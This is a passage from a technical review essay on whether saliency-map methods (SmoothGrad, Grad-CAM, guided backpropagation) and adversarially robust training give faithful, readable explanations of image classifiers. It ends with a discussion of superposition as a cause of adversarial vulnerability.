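On the ReLU network, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM reduced complexity by about a quarter, and all of that reduction counts as a gap. Smoothing the activation function before training nearly halved the complexity of the raw gradient, with no gap, because the raw gradient needs no surrogate. As Ilyas and colleagues' argument predicts, complexity fell without a gap only when the network itself was changed.

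How much SmoothGrad removes depends heavily on the network. In the larger networks that Mehrpanah and colleagues tested on ImageNet, it lowered the complexity by only 6% for a ResNet-50, from .263 to .247, and by less than 1% for a vision transformer. Grad-CAM still made a large difference on the ResNet-50, with a complexity of .133 and a gap of .130 in the published conference version.

### What the frequency measure misses

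The proxy for the gap compares only how coarse or fine two maps are overall. Flipping a heat map from left to right, so that it highlights a wall instead of the dog, leaves the expected frequency unchanged, so the gap is zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues list insensitivity to shifts and rotations among the measure's advantages, but it is a serious weakness in a measure of faithfulness. A large gap shows that a method has changed the map's texture, but a small gap is no evidence that the map is right. Integrated gradients, for example, has a gap of only .007 on the ReLU network, but Bilodeau and colleagues found that it was close to random guessing for inferring how the output responds to a single feature.

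The measure takes the raw gradient as the standard of faithfulness, so the raw gradient always has a gap of zero. This assumes that the raw gradient is faithful, which the previous section questioned. If some of the speckle comes from slopes that training leaves undetermined, a method that removed only those specks would still have a nonzero gap, even though it lost little that matters for the decision.

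A map can also have low complexity without being interpretable. One that fades evenly from left to right would have a very low expected frequency, but people would learn nothing about the dog from it. The measure doesn't test what people can learn from a map.

The set-up also favoured the smoothed network. The Imagenette networks had only five layers, and Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training each one when it reached 60% accuracy on held-out photographs, to compare networks of similar ability. When they removed this limit, networks with smoother activations ended up less accurate, and the relation between smoothness and fine detail became less clear. We would expect the lower accuracy if the fine patterns help with classification. The result of .202 with no gap therefore comes from a weak classifier, and a fully trained smoothed network would probably have cleaner gradients but lower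 accuracy than an unsmoothed one.

Other results suggest that the activation function is only part of the cause. In vision transformers trained on Imagenette, the version with ReLUs had slightly less complex gradients than one with a smoother activation (.239 against .248), contrary to the theory. Batch normalisation, a common component that rescales activations during training, greatly increased the fine detail. Adding noise to the training images had a negligible effect, whereas Smilkov and colleagues reported that it sharpened the maps. They judged the maps by eye and used different networks, so the two findings may not conflict.

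### Maps that survive random weights

A constraint might remove much more than the non-robust features. *Guided backpropagation* produces some of the clearest heat maps by computing the gradient layer by layer, from the output back to the pixels, and setting negative values to zero at every ReLU. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They randomized a trained network's weights layer by layer, from the top down, until all the weights were random, and recomputed the maps at each stage.

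The raw gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network was randomised. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps, didn't change however much of the network was randomised. On an ImageNet network, people could still make out the bird in the integrated gradients map after several stages of randomisation, but the ranking of pixels by signed score became unrelated to the original almost at once.

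In another test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the network had used its shape, while the raw gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially.

Adebayo and colleagues compare the unchanging maps to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. They explain the resemblance using a network with one layer of 3 by 3 filters, followed by ReLUs and a sum. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby filters are active. That pattern stays the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so outlines appear even if the weights are random. Someone who finds such a map convincing may be recognising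 the photograph rather than learning anything about the network.

Later work has cast doubt on how much the test can establish. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that unrelated random noise gets about the lowest possible value on one of the usual similarity scores, so a speckled map can pass just because it is noisy. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also suggests that randomising the weights may make a network less smooth and add noise to its gradients.

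Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so a faithful map will leave the lake blank whether or not the upper layers are random. In a ResNet-34, *skip connections*, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, preserved enough that the scores of the 1,000 classes after a layer was randomised still correlated with the original scores. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of images with blurred patches, guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the output substantially better than the raw gradient did, although it fails the randomisation test.

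The test's result also depends on the choice of images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determines the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the test. In a photograph of a single object, a random network may also respond mainly to that object's edges, so the maps of the trained and random networks would look alike even if the method worked.

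These criticisms are good reasons not to use the test to rank explanation methods. But the original worry remains for photographs of single objects, where a guided backpropagation map looks the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Guided backpropagation's success with blurred patches doesn't remove this worry either. Covering part of an object is a large change, and an outline of the object may predict the effect of that change quite well without showing any of the patterns that a small perturbation alters.

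### Faithfulness over a wider neighbourhood

So far, we have treated smoothing as a departure from the network. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give the strongest reason to doubt this. They show that eight popular methods, including SmoothGrad, SHAP and the raw gradient, all approximate the network with a simple model in some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error.

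For SmoothGrad, the simple model is linear, with weights w, and the neighbourhood consists of the noisy copies x + g. The best weights minimise

E[ ‖∇f(x + g) − w‖² ]

The mean minimises the average squared distance, so the best w is the average of ∇f(x + g), which is the SmoothGrad map. As σ shrinks to zero, the map becomes the raw gradient. On this view, the raw gradient is the right answer for an extremely small neighbourhood and SmoothGrad for a larger one.

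Suppose a score changes by t + 0.3 · sin(20t) when the photograph moves a distance t in some direction. The raw slope at t = 0 is 7. Averaging with σ = 0.15 removes nearly all of the sine term and reduces the slope to 1.07.

| Distance moved | Actual change in the score | Predicted from the raw slope | Predicted from the smoothed slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 3.5 | 0.53 |
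| 1 | 1.27 | 7 | 1.07 |

The raw slope is much better for the smallest change, but the smoothed slope is much better for the two larger ones, so neither is more faithful for all three.

Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that an explanation drawn from a family of simple models can't, in general, be accurate everywhere. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any model in the family can achieve over all possible inputs. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. If the network itself belongs to the family, d is zero and the problem disappears. For instance, the raw gradient and SmoothGrad both recover the weights of a linear model exactly.

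They illustrated the theorem with a small neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. SmoothGrad and the raw gradient were best at identifying unimportant inputs when the test added Gaussian noise to those inputs, while SHAP, integrated gradients and three other methods were best when the test set them to zero. This supports the point that the right method depends on the type of change. It doesn't show that smoothing helps, because the raw gradient, which isn't smoothed, also did well in the noise test. The experiments also didn't include images.

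This defence has other limits. The best linear approximation in a neighbourhood may still be a poor one, so a SmoothGrad map should come with a measurement of how well it predicts the score there. The framework does not cover Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation, so it gives no reason to call them faithful for any neighbourhood. Han and colleagues also assume that the simple model is interpretable, and leave to user studies the question of what people can do with an explanation.

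Even so, their result undermines the claim that smoothing makes an explanation unfaithful. A smoothed map may show more faithfully than an unsmoothed one how a prediction would respond to ordinary camera noise, and the fine detail it omits may be irrelevant to that question. The theorem also applies equally to standardly and adversarially trained networks, unless the network is simple enough to belong to the interpretable family.

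Ilyas and colleagues studied a different range of changes, the tiny ones that can switch a network's label from dog to cat. A smoothed map has no guarantee of faithfulness at that scale, and smoothing averages away the network's sharpest responses. Researchers could publish a separate map for each size of change and label it accordingly, which would be more honest than publishing a single map for everything. But the map for tiny changes would be the raw gradient or something very like it, which people still couldn't read.

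## Why robust training makes input gradients interpretable, and what it costs

Robust training changes the network itself so that its raw gradient is readable, whereas smoothing gives a readable heat map only of a surrogate. Researchers developed robust training mainly to protect networks against attacks, and the clearer heat maps were an unexpected benefit.

### Training against the worst perturbation

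Where standard training minimises the average loss L(x, y; θ) over the weights θ, adversarial training minimises

E[ max L(x + δ, y; θ) ], with the maximum over all δ in Δ

where Δ is again the set of permitted changes. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so the algorithm approximates it. It moves the pixel values of a photograph a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings them back within the limit if they have gone past it, and repeats this a few times. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered photograph.

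In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels as an image. The gradients of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people recognise much more closely than those of standard networks did. Researchers now call such gradients *perceptually aligned*.

Tsipras and colleagues explain this by noting that people don't react to the changes in Δ, and a network with a low loss on all of them can't react much either, so it should be closer to human vision. This is a good reason to expect fewer invisible patterns in the gradient. But a network that ignores the same changes as people may still rely on different features, for example by comparing the brightness of arbitrary blocks of the photograph.

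They also proved that robustness can reduce accuracy however much data there is. In their example, one strong feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. Many weak features each have a mean of +η or −η, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 1. With 2,500 weak features and η = 0.06, the expected value of their average is three of its standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so a classifier that uses this average is right 99.9% of the time. An adversary who shifts every weak feature by 0.12 toward the wrong label puts the expected value equally far on the wrong side, and the classifier is then right 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without this attack.

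The theorem covers every possible classifier for these data. If the strong feature agrees with the label with probability p, a classifier that is wrong on a share q of ordinary inputs has an accuracy under attack of at most

q · p / (1 − p)

When p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% accuracy can be at most 19% accurate under attack. The Gaussian theorems described earlier compare two training methods, but in this example no method could produce a classifier that is both very accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues offer the example as a possible explanation of the losses researchers had already observed, but it doesn't show that photographs behave the same way.

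### Gradient penalties and noisy copies

Readable gradients don't depend on adversarial training in particular. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, penalised steep gradients directly, by minimising

L(x, y; θ) + λ‖∇ₓL(x, y; θ)‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They suspected that methods such as SmoothGrad hide a network's real sensitivity to background pixels, and that the need for smoothing is a symptom of a problem with the network. This is close to the argument that Ilyas and colleagues made two years later.

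On small networks that classify digits and house numbers, the penalised gradients looked smoother and made more sense as explanations, although Ross and Doshi-Velez say they can't quantify this. Adversarial training improved the gradients only slightly in their experiments. This may be because they used a weak version of it, with a one-step attack and a mixture of ordinary and altered images.

Ross and Doshi-Velez also ran a pilot study with 11 people. Each person saw 30 images of digits that an attack had altered until a network misread them as a different target digit, and gave the two most plausible labels for each. For handwritten digits, people chose the target as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the images that fooled the penalised network and 2.0% of those that fooled the standard one. For house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. The researchers called a mistake reasonable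 if people found the target plausible or couldn't recognise any digit. By this measure, 41.8% of the penalised network's mistakes on handwritten digits were reasonable, compared with 26.0% of the standard network's. On house numbers, the figures were 81.5% and 63.3%. The p-values for these differences in reasonable mistakes were 0.07 and 0.08, so chance could explain them.

The study suggests that fooling the penalised network takes changes that people can see. It doesn't show that people understand the penalised network's heat maps, because nobody in the study was asked to read one.

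Another way to make a classifier robust, *randomised smoothing*, adds noise to many copies of a photograph, runs the network on each copy and averages the resulting probabilities. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet photographs. They started from a photograph of one class and repeatedly followed the gradient of another class's score, until they had changed the pixel values by about 0.1 on average. With a standard network, the photograph became grainy, but with the smoothed network, it took on features of the target class. The procedure tended to draw a single object when the smoothing noise was high and to scatter features across the picture when it was low. They also started from random images drawn from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the target class's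 photographs. The results resembled the target class but often lacked overall coherence, and one picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

At each step, Kaur and colleagues averaged the gradients for 20 noisy copies of the image, the same way SmoothGrad makes a heat map. Here, though, SmoothGrad's surrogate also makes the predictions, so the map comes much closer to describing the classifier in use. The match still isn't exact, because they averaged the scores, while the smoothed classifier averages the probabilities. They preferred the scores because the pictures looked better.

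### Slopes on and off the data manifold

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposes an explanation, based on the shape of the data, for why robustness and readable gradients go together. A small colour photograph has 3,072 pixel values, but most combinations of values look like static. Realistic photographs lie on or near a much smaller curved surface, called the *data manifold*. Some small changes to a photograph, such as turning a dog's head slightly, stay on this surface, while others, such as adding static, leave it.

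Let P be the operation that keeps only the part of a change that stays on the manifold. It splits the gradient of a score f into an on-manifold part P∇f and an off-manifold part ∇f − P∇f. Srinivas and colleagues measure how far the gradient is off the manifold by

‖∇f − P∇f‖² / ‖∇f‖²

They measure the network's off-manifold sensitivity by adding random noise u to the photograph and comparing the effect of its off-manifold part, u_off, with the effect of all of it:

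E[ (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ] / E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ]

Their first theorem is that these two ratios become equal as the noise shrinks to zero. For tiny noise, the change in f is the gradient multiplied by the noise. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction, the average squared change is σ²‖∇f‖² for all the noise and σ²‖∇f − P∇f‖² for its off-manifold part, so σ² cancels in the ratio. So if the off-manifold part of tiny noise accounts for little of the change in f, the gradient lies almost entirely along the manifold, and vice versa. The equality may fail for larger noise, especially where the manifold is strongly curved.

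Srinivas and colleagues estimated a 128-dimensional manifold for these photographs. A gradient pointing in a random direction would have about 96% of its squared length off such a manifold, so it would look almost entirely like static.

A gradient could lie on the data manifold and still highlight the wrong things, such as a wall behind a dog. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each photograph into a *signal*, the smallest set of pixels whose removal leaves the rest independent of the label, and a *distractor*, everything else. If dogs and cats appear equally often in front of every kind of wall, the wall is a distractor.

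They then consider the *Bayes-optimal* classifier, which knows the true probability of every class for every photograph. Its gradient for class i is

∇log p(i | x) = ∇log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇log p(x | j)

On the wall, every class has the same gradient ∇log p(x | j), because the wall has nothing to do with the class. Since the probabilities p(j | x) add up to one, the two terms cancel and the gradient there is zero. The best possible classifier's heat map would therefore show only the signal. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise that this is what people perceive as an aligned gradient.

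The proof needs a stronger condition than their definition provides. Suppose every picture shows two lamps, each red or green, and the label records whether the colours match. Either lamp on its own is unrelated to the label, so the definition lets one of them count as a distractor. But the best classifier needs both lamps, and its gradient is nonzero on both. The cancellation works if the distractor remains unrelated to the label once the signal is known, as with the wall.

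### How much robustness is best

Robust training doesn't know where the manifold is. A gradient penalty, for example, punishes steepness equally in all directions. Srinivas and colleagues argue that it nevertheless mostly removes off-manifold slopes, because the penalty splits into two parts:

λ‖∇f‖² = λ‖P∇f‖² + λ‖∇f − P∇f‖²

The network needs on-manifold slopes to tell dogs from cats, so flattening them raises its error on the training photographs. It can flatten the off-manifold slopes without raising that error. They acknowledge that this argument is not a rigorous proof, since it leaves out the difference between signal and distractor.

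They tested the idea on 18-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, noise or adversarial training, at many strengths. To see whether the gradients looked natural, they compared them with the *score* of a diffusion model, which is the direction of change that would make a picture more typical of real photographs. If D(x) is the model's estimate of x with noise of standard deviation σ removed, the score is (D(x) − x)/σ². They measured the similarity between the gradient and the score with a standard measure of how alike two pictures look to people, based on the activations of another network.

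As robust training got stronger, the networks went through three regimes. *Weakly robust* networks were accurate, but reacted more to random changes off the manifold than to changes on it, and their gradients looked noisy. In the *Bayes-aligned* regime, sensitivity to on-manifold changes stayed roughly constant, while sensitivity to off-manifold changes fell below it. These networks were still accurate, and their gradients were most similar to the diffusion model's score. *Excessively robust* networks also stopped reacting to changes on the manifold. Their accuracy fell steeply, and their gradients became less similar to the score again. The pattern was much the same for all training methods, and gradients on ImageNet also became more similar to the score as robustness increased.

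In another test, they placed a letter A next to each handwritten digit as a distractor. A standard network reacted less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network.

Srinivas and colleagues differ from Ilyas and colleagues on what robust training removes. If Srinivas and colleagues are right, much of the speckle in a standard network's gradient comes from slopes that hardly matter for real photographs, so training can remove it with little loss of accuracy. In Ilyas and colleagues' account, robust training removes useful non-robust features. These vary between real photographs, so removing them should make the network less accurate.

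The experiments can't fully separate these two accounts. Srinivas and colleagues estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each photograph to 128 numbers and then reconstructs it. Compression like this tends to discard faint patterns, so a faint pattern that helps predict the label could count as off-manifold even though it occurs in real photographs.

The comparison with the diffusion model has a different weakness. On CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues summed the gradients of all ten class scores before softmax. Srinivas and Fleuret had already shown that adding the same function to every score can change the pattern of these gradients without changing any prediction. Some of the likeness to natural photographs could therefore come from a part of the gradient that doesn't affect classification. Srinivas and colleagues got similar results using only one class's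 score, but the same objection applies.

### Training the gradients directly

If robustness leads to aligned gradients, aligned gradients might also lead to robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this without showing the network any perturbed photographs. They added a term to the ordinary loss:

λ Σₜ [ 1 − cos(∇fₜ(x), g(x, t)) ]

Here fₜ is the score for class t, and g(x, t) is a direction that should make the photograph x look more like class t. The cosine is 1 when the two directions match. They tried several choices of g, including the difference between x and a single photograph of class t, the difference between x and the average of that class, and a direction computed from a diffusion model. They checked by eye that the resulting gradients were aligned, then attacked the networks.

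| Training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy under attack, length 0.5 | Accuracy under attack, 8/255 per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients aimed at one photograph per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients matched to a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, length 0.5 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |

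Even the crude version, which uses one arbitrary photograph per class as the target, made the network much more robust. Increasing λ made the gradients look better and the network more robust.

This result partly addresses the worry that training for attractive gradients would improve only the gradients. A network could in principle satisfy part of the new term by adding the same function to every score, which would leave its predictions as fragile as before. The gain in robustness shows that the predictions changed too.

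But the diffusion-based version lost 15 points of accuracy, twice as much as adversarial training did. The accuracy of a vision transformer trained from scratch, however, rose from 80.51% to 85.75%. Ganz and colleagues suggest that the extra term kept a very flexible network from overfitting a small dataset.

### The price in accuracy, computing and data

Papers on robust networks usually report how accurate their networks are, but not how accurate a standard network would have been. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates the difference for the 186 robust networks on the public leaderboard RobustBench. It compares nearly all of them with a standardly trained network of the same architecture, or of a related one if no figure was available for the same one.

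| Dataset and attack limit | Robust networks | Their mean accuracy on ordinary photographs | Mean difference, same or related architecture | Mean difference, same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, length 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −3.50 points | −4.04 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.49% | −7.59 points | −7.92 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.61% | −17.47 points | −13.96 points |
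| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.12% | −8.52 points | −8.52 points |

The networks date from 2018 to 2024, and the recent ones do better than these averages. The most robust CIFAR-10 network correctly classifies 93.6% of ordinary photographs and 75.28% of attacked ones. On ImageNet, the ten most robust networks average 77.94% on ordinary photographs, while the best standard network reaches 91.0%. These ImageNet networks also differ in architecture and training data, so the matched figures are a fairer estimate of how much robust training lowers accuracy.

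Robust training also takes more computation. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that their gradient penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, and that their one-step adversarial training roughly tripled it. Each attack step adds a forward and backward pass through the network, so a three-step attack, which is common on ImageNet, takes about four times as many passes as standard training. Randomised smoothing also requires more computation after training, because every prediction requires many runs of the network.

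Adversarial training also needs a lot of data. On a dataset with only 5,000 training photographs, Ganz and colleagues measured an accuracy of 54.99% with adversarial training and 82.60% with standard training.

Readable gradients may need much less robustness than networks on the leaderboard have. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 against much smaller perturbations than usual. When each input value could change by at most 1/255, the gradients already looked aligned with human perception. Accuracy on unperturbed images was 90.95%, compared with 90.88% after standard training and 87.25% after training with the usual limit of 8/255. The network trained with the 1/255 limit was still easy to fool, since its accuracy fell to 4.53% when an attack could change every value by up to 8/255.

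This would mean that training can make gradients readable with almost no loss of accuracy, but the standard network in the comparison was weak. Bunzel lists 96.0% accuracy for the same architecture with standard training, about five points higher, so training with a small perturbation limit might reduce the accuracy of a fully trained network. Aggarwal and colleagues also judged the gradients by eye. Srinivas and colleagues found that weakly robust networks don't have aligned gradients. The two findings may not conflict, because a change of 1/255 in all 3,072 values has a length of 0.22, which may already be enough to reach the Bayes-aligned regime.

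Aggarwal and colleagues also used heat maps from the last convolutional layer to draw boxes around birds in photographs. With a standard ResNet-50, 60.37% of the boxes matched the bird's true position closely enough to count as correct. The weakest adversarial training they tried raised this to 77.93% but lowered accuracy at identifying the species from 81.12% to 78.69%. Both figures were lower with stronger adversarial training than with the weakest.

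### Readable gradients and faithful ones

Checking a map against a box around the bird can show that the map is plausible, but not that the network used the bird. Similarity to a diffusion model's score can't show that a gradient is faithful either, because the score depends only on what photographs look like and not on the classifier. Srinivas and colleagues even chose the diffusion model's noise level to make the score look as good as possible, although they did so before running the comparison.

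Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, cite guided backpropagation to show that a sharp picture needn't reflect what the network has learned. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 against attacks of many strengths and tested the gradients with remove-and-retrain. They removed the highest-scoring pixels in one test and the lowest-scoring in another, and compared each result with a random ranking.

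Gradients generally did better on both tests as the attacks used in training became stronger. In the test that removed the lowest-scoring pixels, this did not hold for the plain gradients of networks trained against attacks limited in Euclidean length. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values improved the results further. But the networks with the best gradients were the least accurate, and even the standard network classified only 73.6% of the test photographs correctly.

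This agrees with Shah and colleagues' finding that adversarial training improves the ranking of pixels. The same objection to retraining a new network applies. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Srinivas and colleagues tested agreement, which would mean altering part of a photograph and comparing the change in the score with the change the gradient predicts.

Even a perfectly aligned gradient can leave out how features combine. Let a and b be the colours of the two lamps, with +1 for red and −1 for green. One classifier computes a · b and another computes a + b. When both lamps are red, both classifiers have a gradient of 1 on each lamp, so their heat maps are identical and clearly show two lamps. If both lamps turn green, the first score stays at 1, while the second falls from 2 to −2. Someone who sees only the heat map can't tell which will happen.

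Background cues cause a different problem. If most of the dogs in the training photographs stand on grass, the grass helps to predict the label, so it is part of the signal and even the best classifier would use it. A faithful map might then have to highlight the grass, but a person who expects the outline of a dog would probably prefer a map that didn't. Srinivas and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. With many varied classes, nearly every background helps to predict the label, so there may be no distractor left and the gradient may highlight the whole photograph.

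The gradient can also miss the grass altogether, like the ear in the earlier example, if a little grass is enough to produce the network's prediction. Robust training limits the effect of small perturbations, but replacing a lawn is a large one, so the prediction may still depend on the grass.

There is also direct evidence that robust networks don't classify as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet networks disagreed, for example about whether a picture showed a lion or a golden retriever. Sixty people chose between the two labels. Another 17 robust networks, not used to make the pictures, matched individual people's choices 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% for two people matching each other and 50% for guessing.

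These pictures are deliberately difficult, and the experiment compares labels rather than gradients. The results also don't show whether standard networks would have agreed with people less. But they show that a robust network can use visible features differently from a person looking at the same picture. A dog's face in the heat map therefore doesn't establish that the network weighs the face as a person would.

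### Explaining a network or replacing it

Tsipras and colleagues describe robust classifiers as learning "fundamentally different feature representations" from standard ones. A heat map of the robust network therefore can't be taken as an explanation of the standard network, even if both have the same architecture and were trained on the same photographs.

The two networks also behave differently. Given their accuracies in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, they must disagree on at least 4% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. They disagree far more on photographs that an attack of length 0.5 has altered to fool the standard network. The standard network gets essentially all of these wrong, while the robust network should get about 71% or more of them right, since it did that well against changes designed to fool it. An explanation borrowed from the robust network would therefore fail in the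 cases where non-robust features decide the answer.

Ilyas and colleagues never claimed otherwise, since they proposed changing the training. For someone choosing which network to use, a robustly trained one may be a good option if a clearer gradient matters more than a few points of accuracy. It doesn't help someone who has to explain a decision a standard network has already made, such as a doctor who needs to know why last month's scan was flagged.

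In that case, the theorem about manifolds might help. For a small change that stays on the manifold, the off-manifold part of the gradient has no effect, so P∇f predicts the change in the score as well as the full gradient does. Anyone with a good estimate of the manifold could compute P∇f for a standard network without retraining it, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that people could read the resulting map. The map would also be faithful only for small changes that keep the photograph realistic. It would leave out many adversarial perturbations, since Kim and colleagues found that attacks on standard networks push photographs further from the manifold than attacks on robust ones do.

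## Whether uninterpretable features can be decomposed after training

A heat map describes a prediction in terms of pixels, which may be the wrong terms. A perturbation that looks like static could be a blend of many internal features, each of which a person would recognise on its own. If so, the premise about redescription is false, and people could interpret a standard network without retraining it.

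### How overlapping features interfere

Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often assume that a layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. Let feature i have strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, scaled to length one. The layer's activations are then h = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, and the network can read off feature j by measuring how far h points along vⱼ:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), with the sum over all i other than j

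The sum on the right is *interference*. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but a layer with n dimensions can have only n such directions. In superposition, the network stores more than n features by letting their directions overlap. This works well as long as few features are active at once.

Suppose a layer with 100 dimensions stores 101 features. One hundred of them, such as grass, wheels and windows, each have their own axis. The last one, a dog's snout, points diagonally between all the axes and overlaps with each by 0.1. An ordinary photograph might contain four of the other features at strength 1, which gives a false snout reading of 4 · 0.1 = 0.4. The network can remove this error by subtracting 0.5 from every snout reading and setting negative results to zero. A real snout adds 1 to the reading, so the result stays positive.

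Now an adversary adds a trace of each of the hundred other features, at strength 0.1. Each trace raises the snout reading by only 0.01, but together they raise it by 1. The layer's activations change exactly as they would if a real snout had appeared, so the later layers produce the same outputs as they would for a real snout. If each trace takes only a slight change to the pixels, a person will notice nothing. Even if they magnified the perturbation, they would probably see static, because grass, wheels and windows have nothing in common except their overlap with the snout.

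In this example, the network has no incomprehensible features. We could explain its mistake by saying that it registered a snout because of faint traces of a hundred other things, all of which a person could recognise.

### Superposition in toy models and real networks

Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. They tested this on a toy model that Elhage and colleagues had introduced in 2022, in which researchers can count the features. Each input x is a list of 100 features. The network compresses the list into 20 hidden units with a matrix of weights W, then tries to rebuild it:

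x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′. When most features are absent from most inputs, the network learns to store more than 20 of them.

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of these networks, varying how often each feature was present from every input to only 10% of inputs. They changed the inputs by 10% of their average length, in the direction that raised the error. Networks that stored more features per hidden unit were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs.

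This experiment varied how often features occurred, so the networks differed in their data as well as their superposition. Gorton and Lewis think the difference in data would, if anything, make the effect look smaller. They also tested whether adversarial training changes superposition, by training networks on a mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. With the same data, adversarial training reduced the number of features per hidden unit. In one pair of networks they compared closely, average interference was about twice as high in the non-robust network. But robust networks were often more robust than their superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the feature directions probably matters too.

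The true features of a real image network are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active directions. They trained the autoencoders on ResNet-18s that classify ImageNet photographs, some with standard training and some with adversarial training against changes of length 1, 3 or 5. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and report that they have no other hypothesis. Another possible explanation is that a robust network ignores many details of a photograph, so its activations vary in fewer ways and are easier to rebuild, however much the directions overlap.

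Gorton and Lewis also counted the active directions before and after an attack. A multi-step attack raised the average from 126 to 351 in the last stage of the network, and by between 12% and 39% in the earlier stages. The snout example predicts this increase, since the adversary there switches on many features slightly. But an autoencoder fitted to ordinary photographs might use more directions for any unfamiliar activations. Gorton and Lewis didn't examine what the directions responded to, so the experiment doesn't show that people could recognise the features that make up the perturbation.

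They had no way to change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they can't say how much of the network's vulnerability comes from superposition. They also suggest that the new network in the relabelling experiment learned from mislabelled photographs because the perturbations contained interfering combinations of useful features, but this explanation is untested.

### Forcing classes to share dimensions

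In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) came closer to intervening on an image classifier. They treated each class as a feature, with its last-layer weights as the feature's direction, and inserted a narrow layer just before the output, so that ten classes might have to share two dimensions.

The experiments began with a toy task in which each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The right answer can be recomputed after any change, so it is clear whether an altered input should get a new label. When the narrow layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Any change that altered the network's answer also altered the right answer. With fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded.

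The successful attacks also pointed in the direction that the theory calls optimal for moving an input from class j to class k,

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where Wₑ compresses the input and wⱼ and wₖ are the class directions. The cosine between the two was 0.92 to 0.97, but this is less impressive than it sounds. The toy network is linear, so the formula simply gives the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and the attack follows a closely related gradient.

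The main test on photographs used vision transformers. If an attack on a picture of a truck exploits the overlap between class directions, it should also shift the scores for other classes, such as horses and ships, by amounts that can be predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual shifts was 0.89 when the ten classes shared two dimensions, but only 0.16 when they had ten dimensions. The network with two dimensions was also less accurate, classifying 58.7% of images correctly compared with 89.3% for the network with ten.

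Stevinson and colleagues then removed the narrow layer and used weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, to compress the activations. The correlation was 0.14 when it took 29 dimensions to account for 95% of the activations' variance, and 0.79 when it took six. Overlap between classes therefore explains attacks on heavily compressed networks much better than attacks on less compressed ones. Superposition in earlier layers might matter in both, but these correlations don't measure it. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

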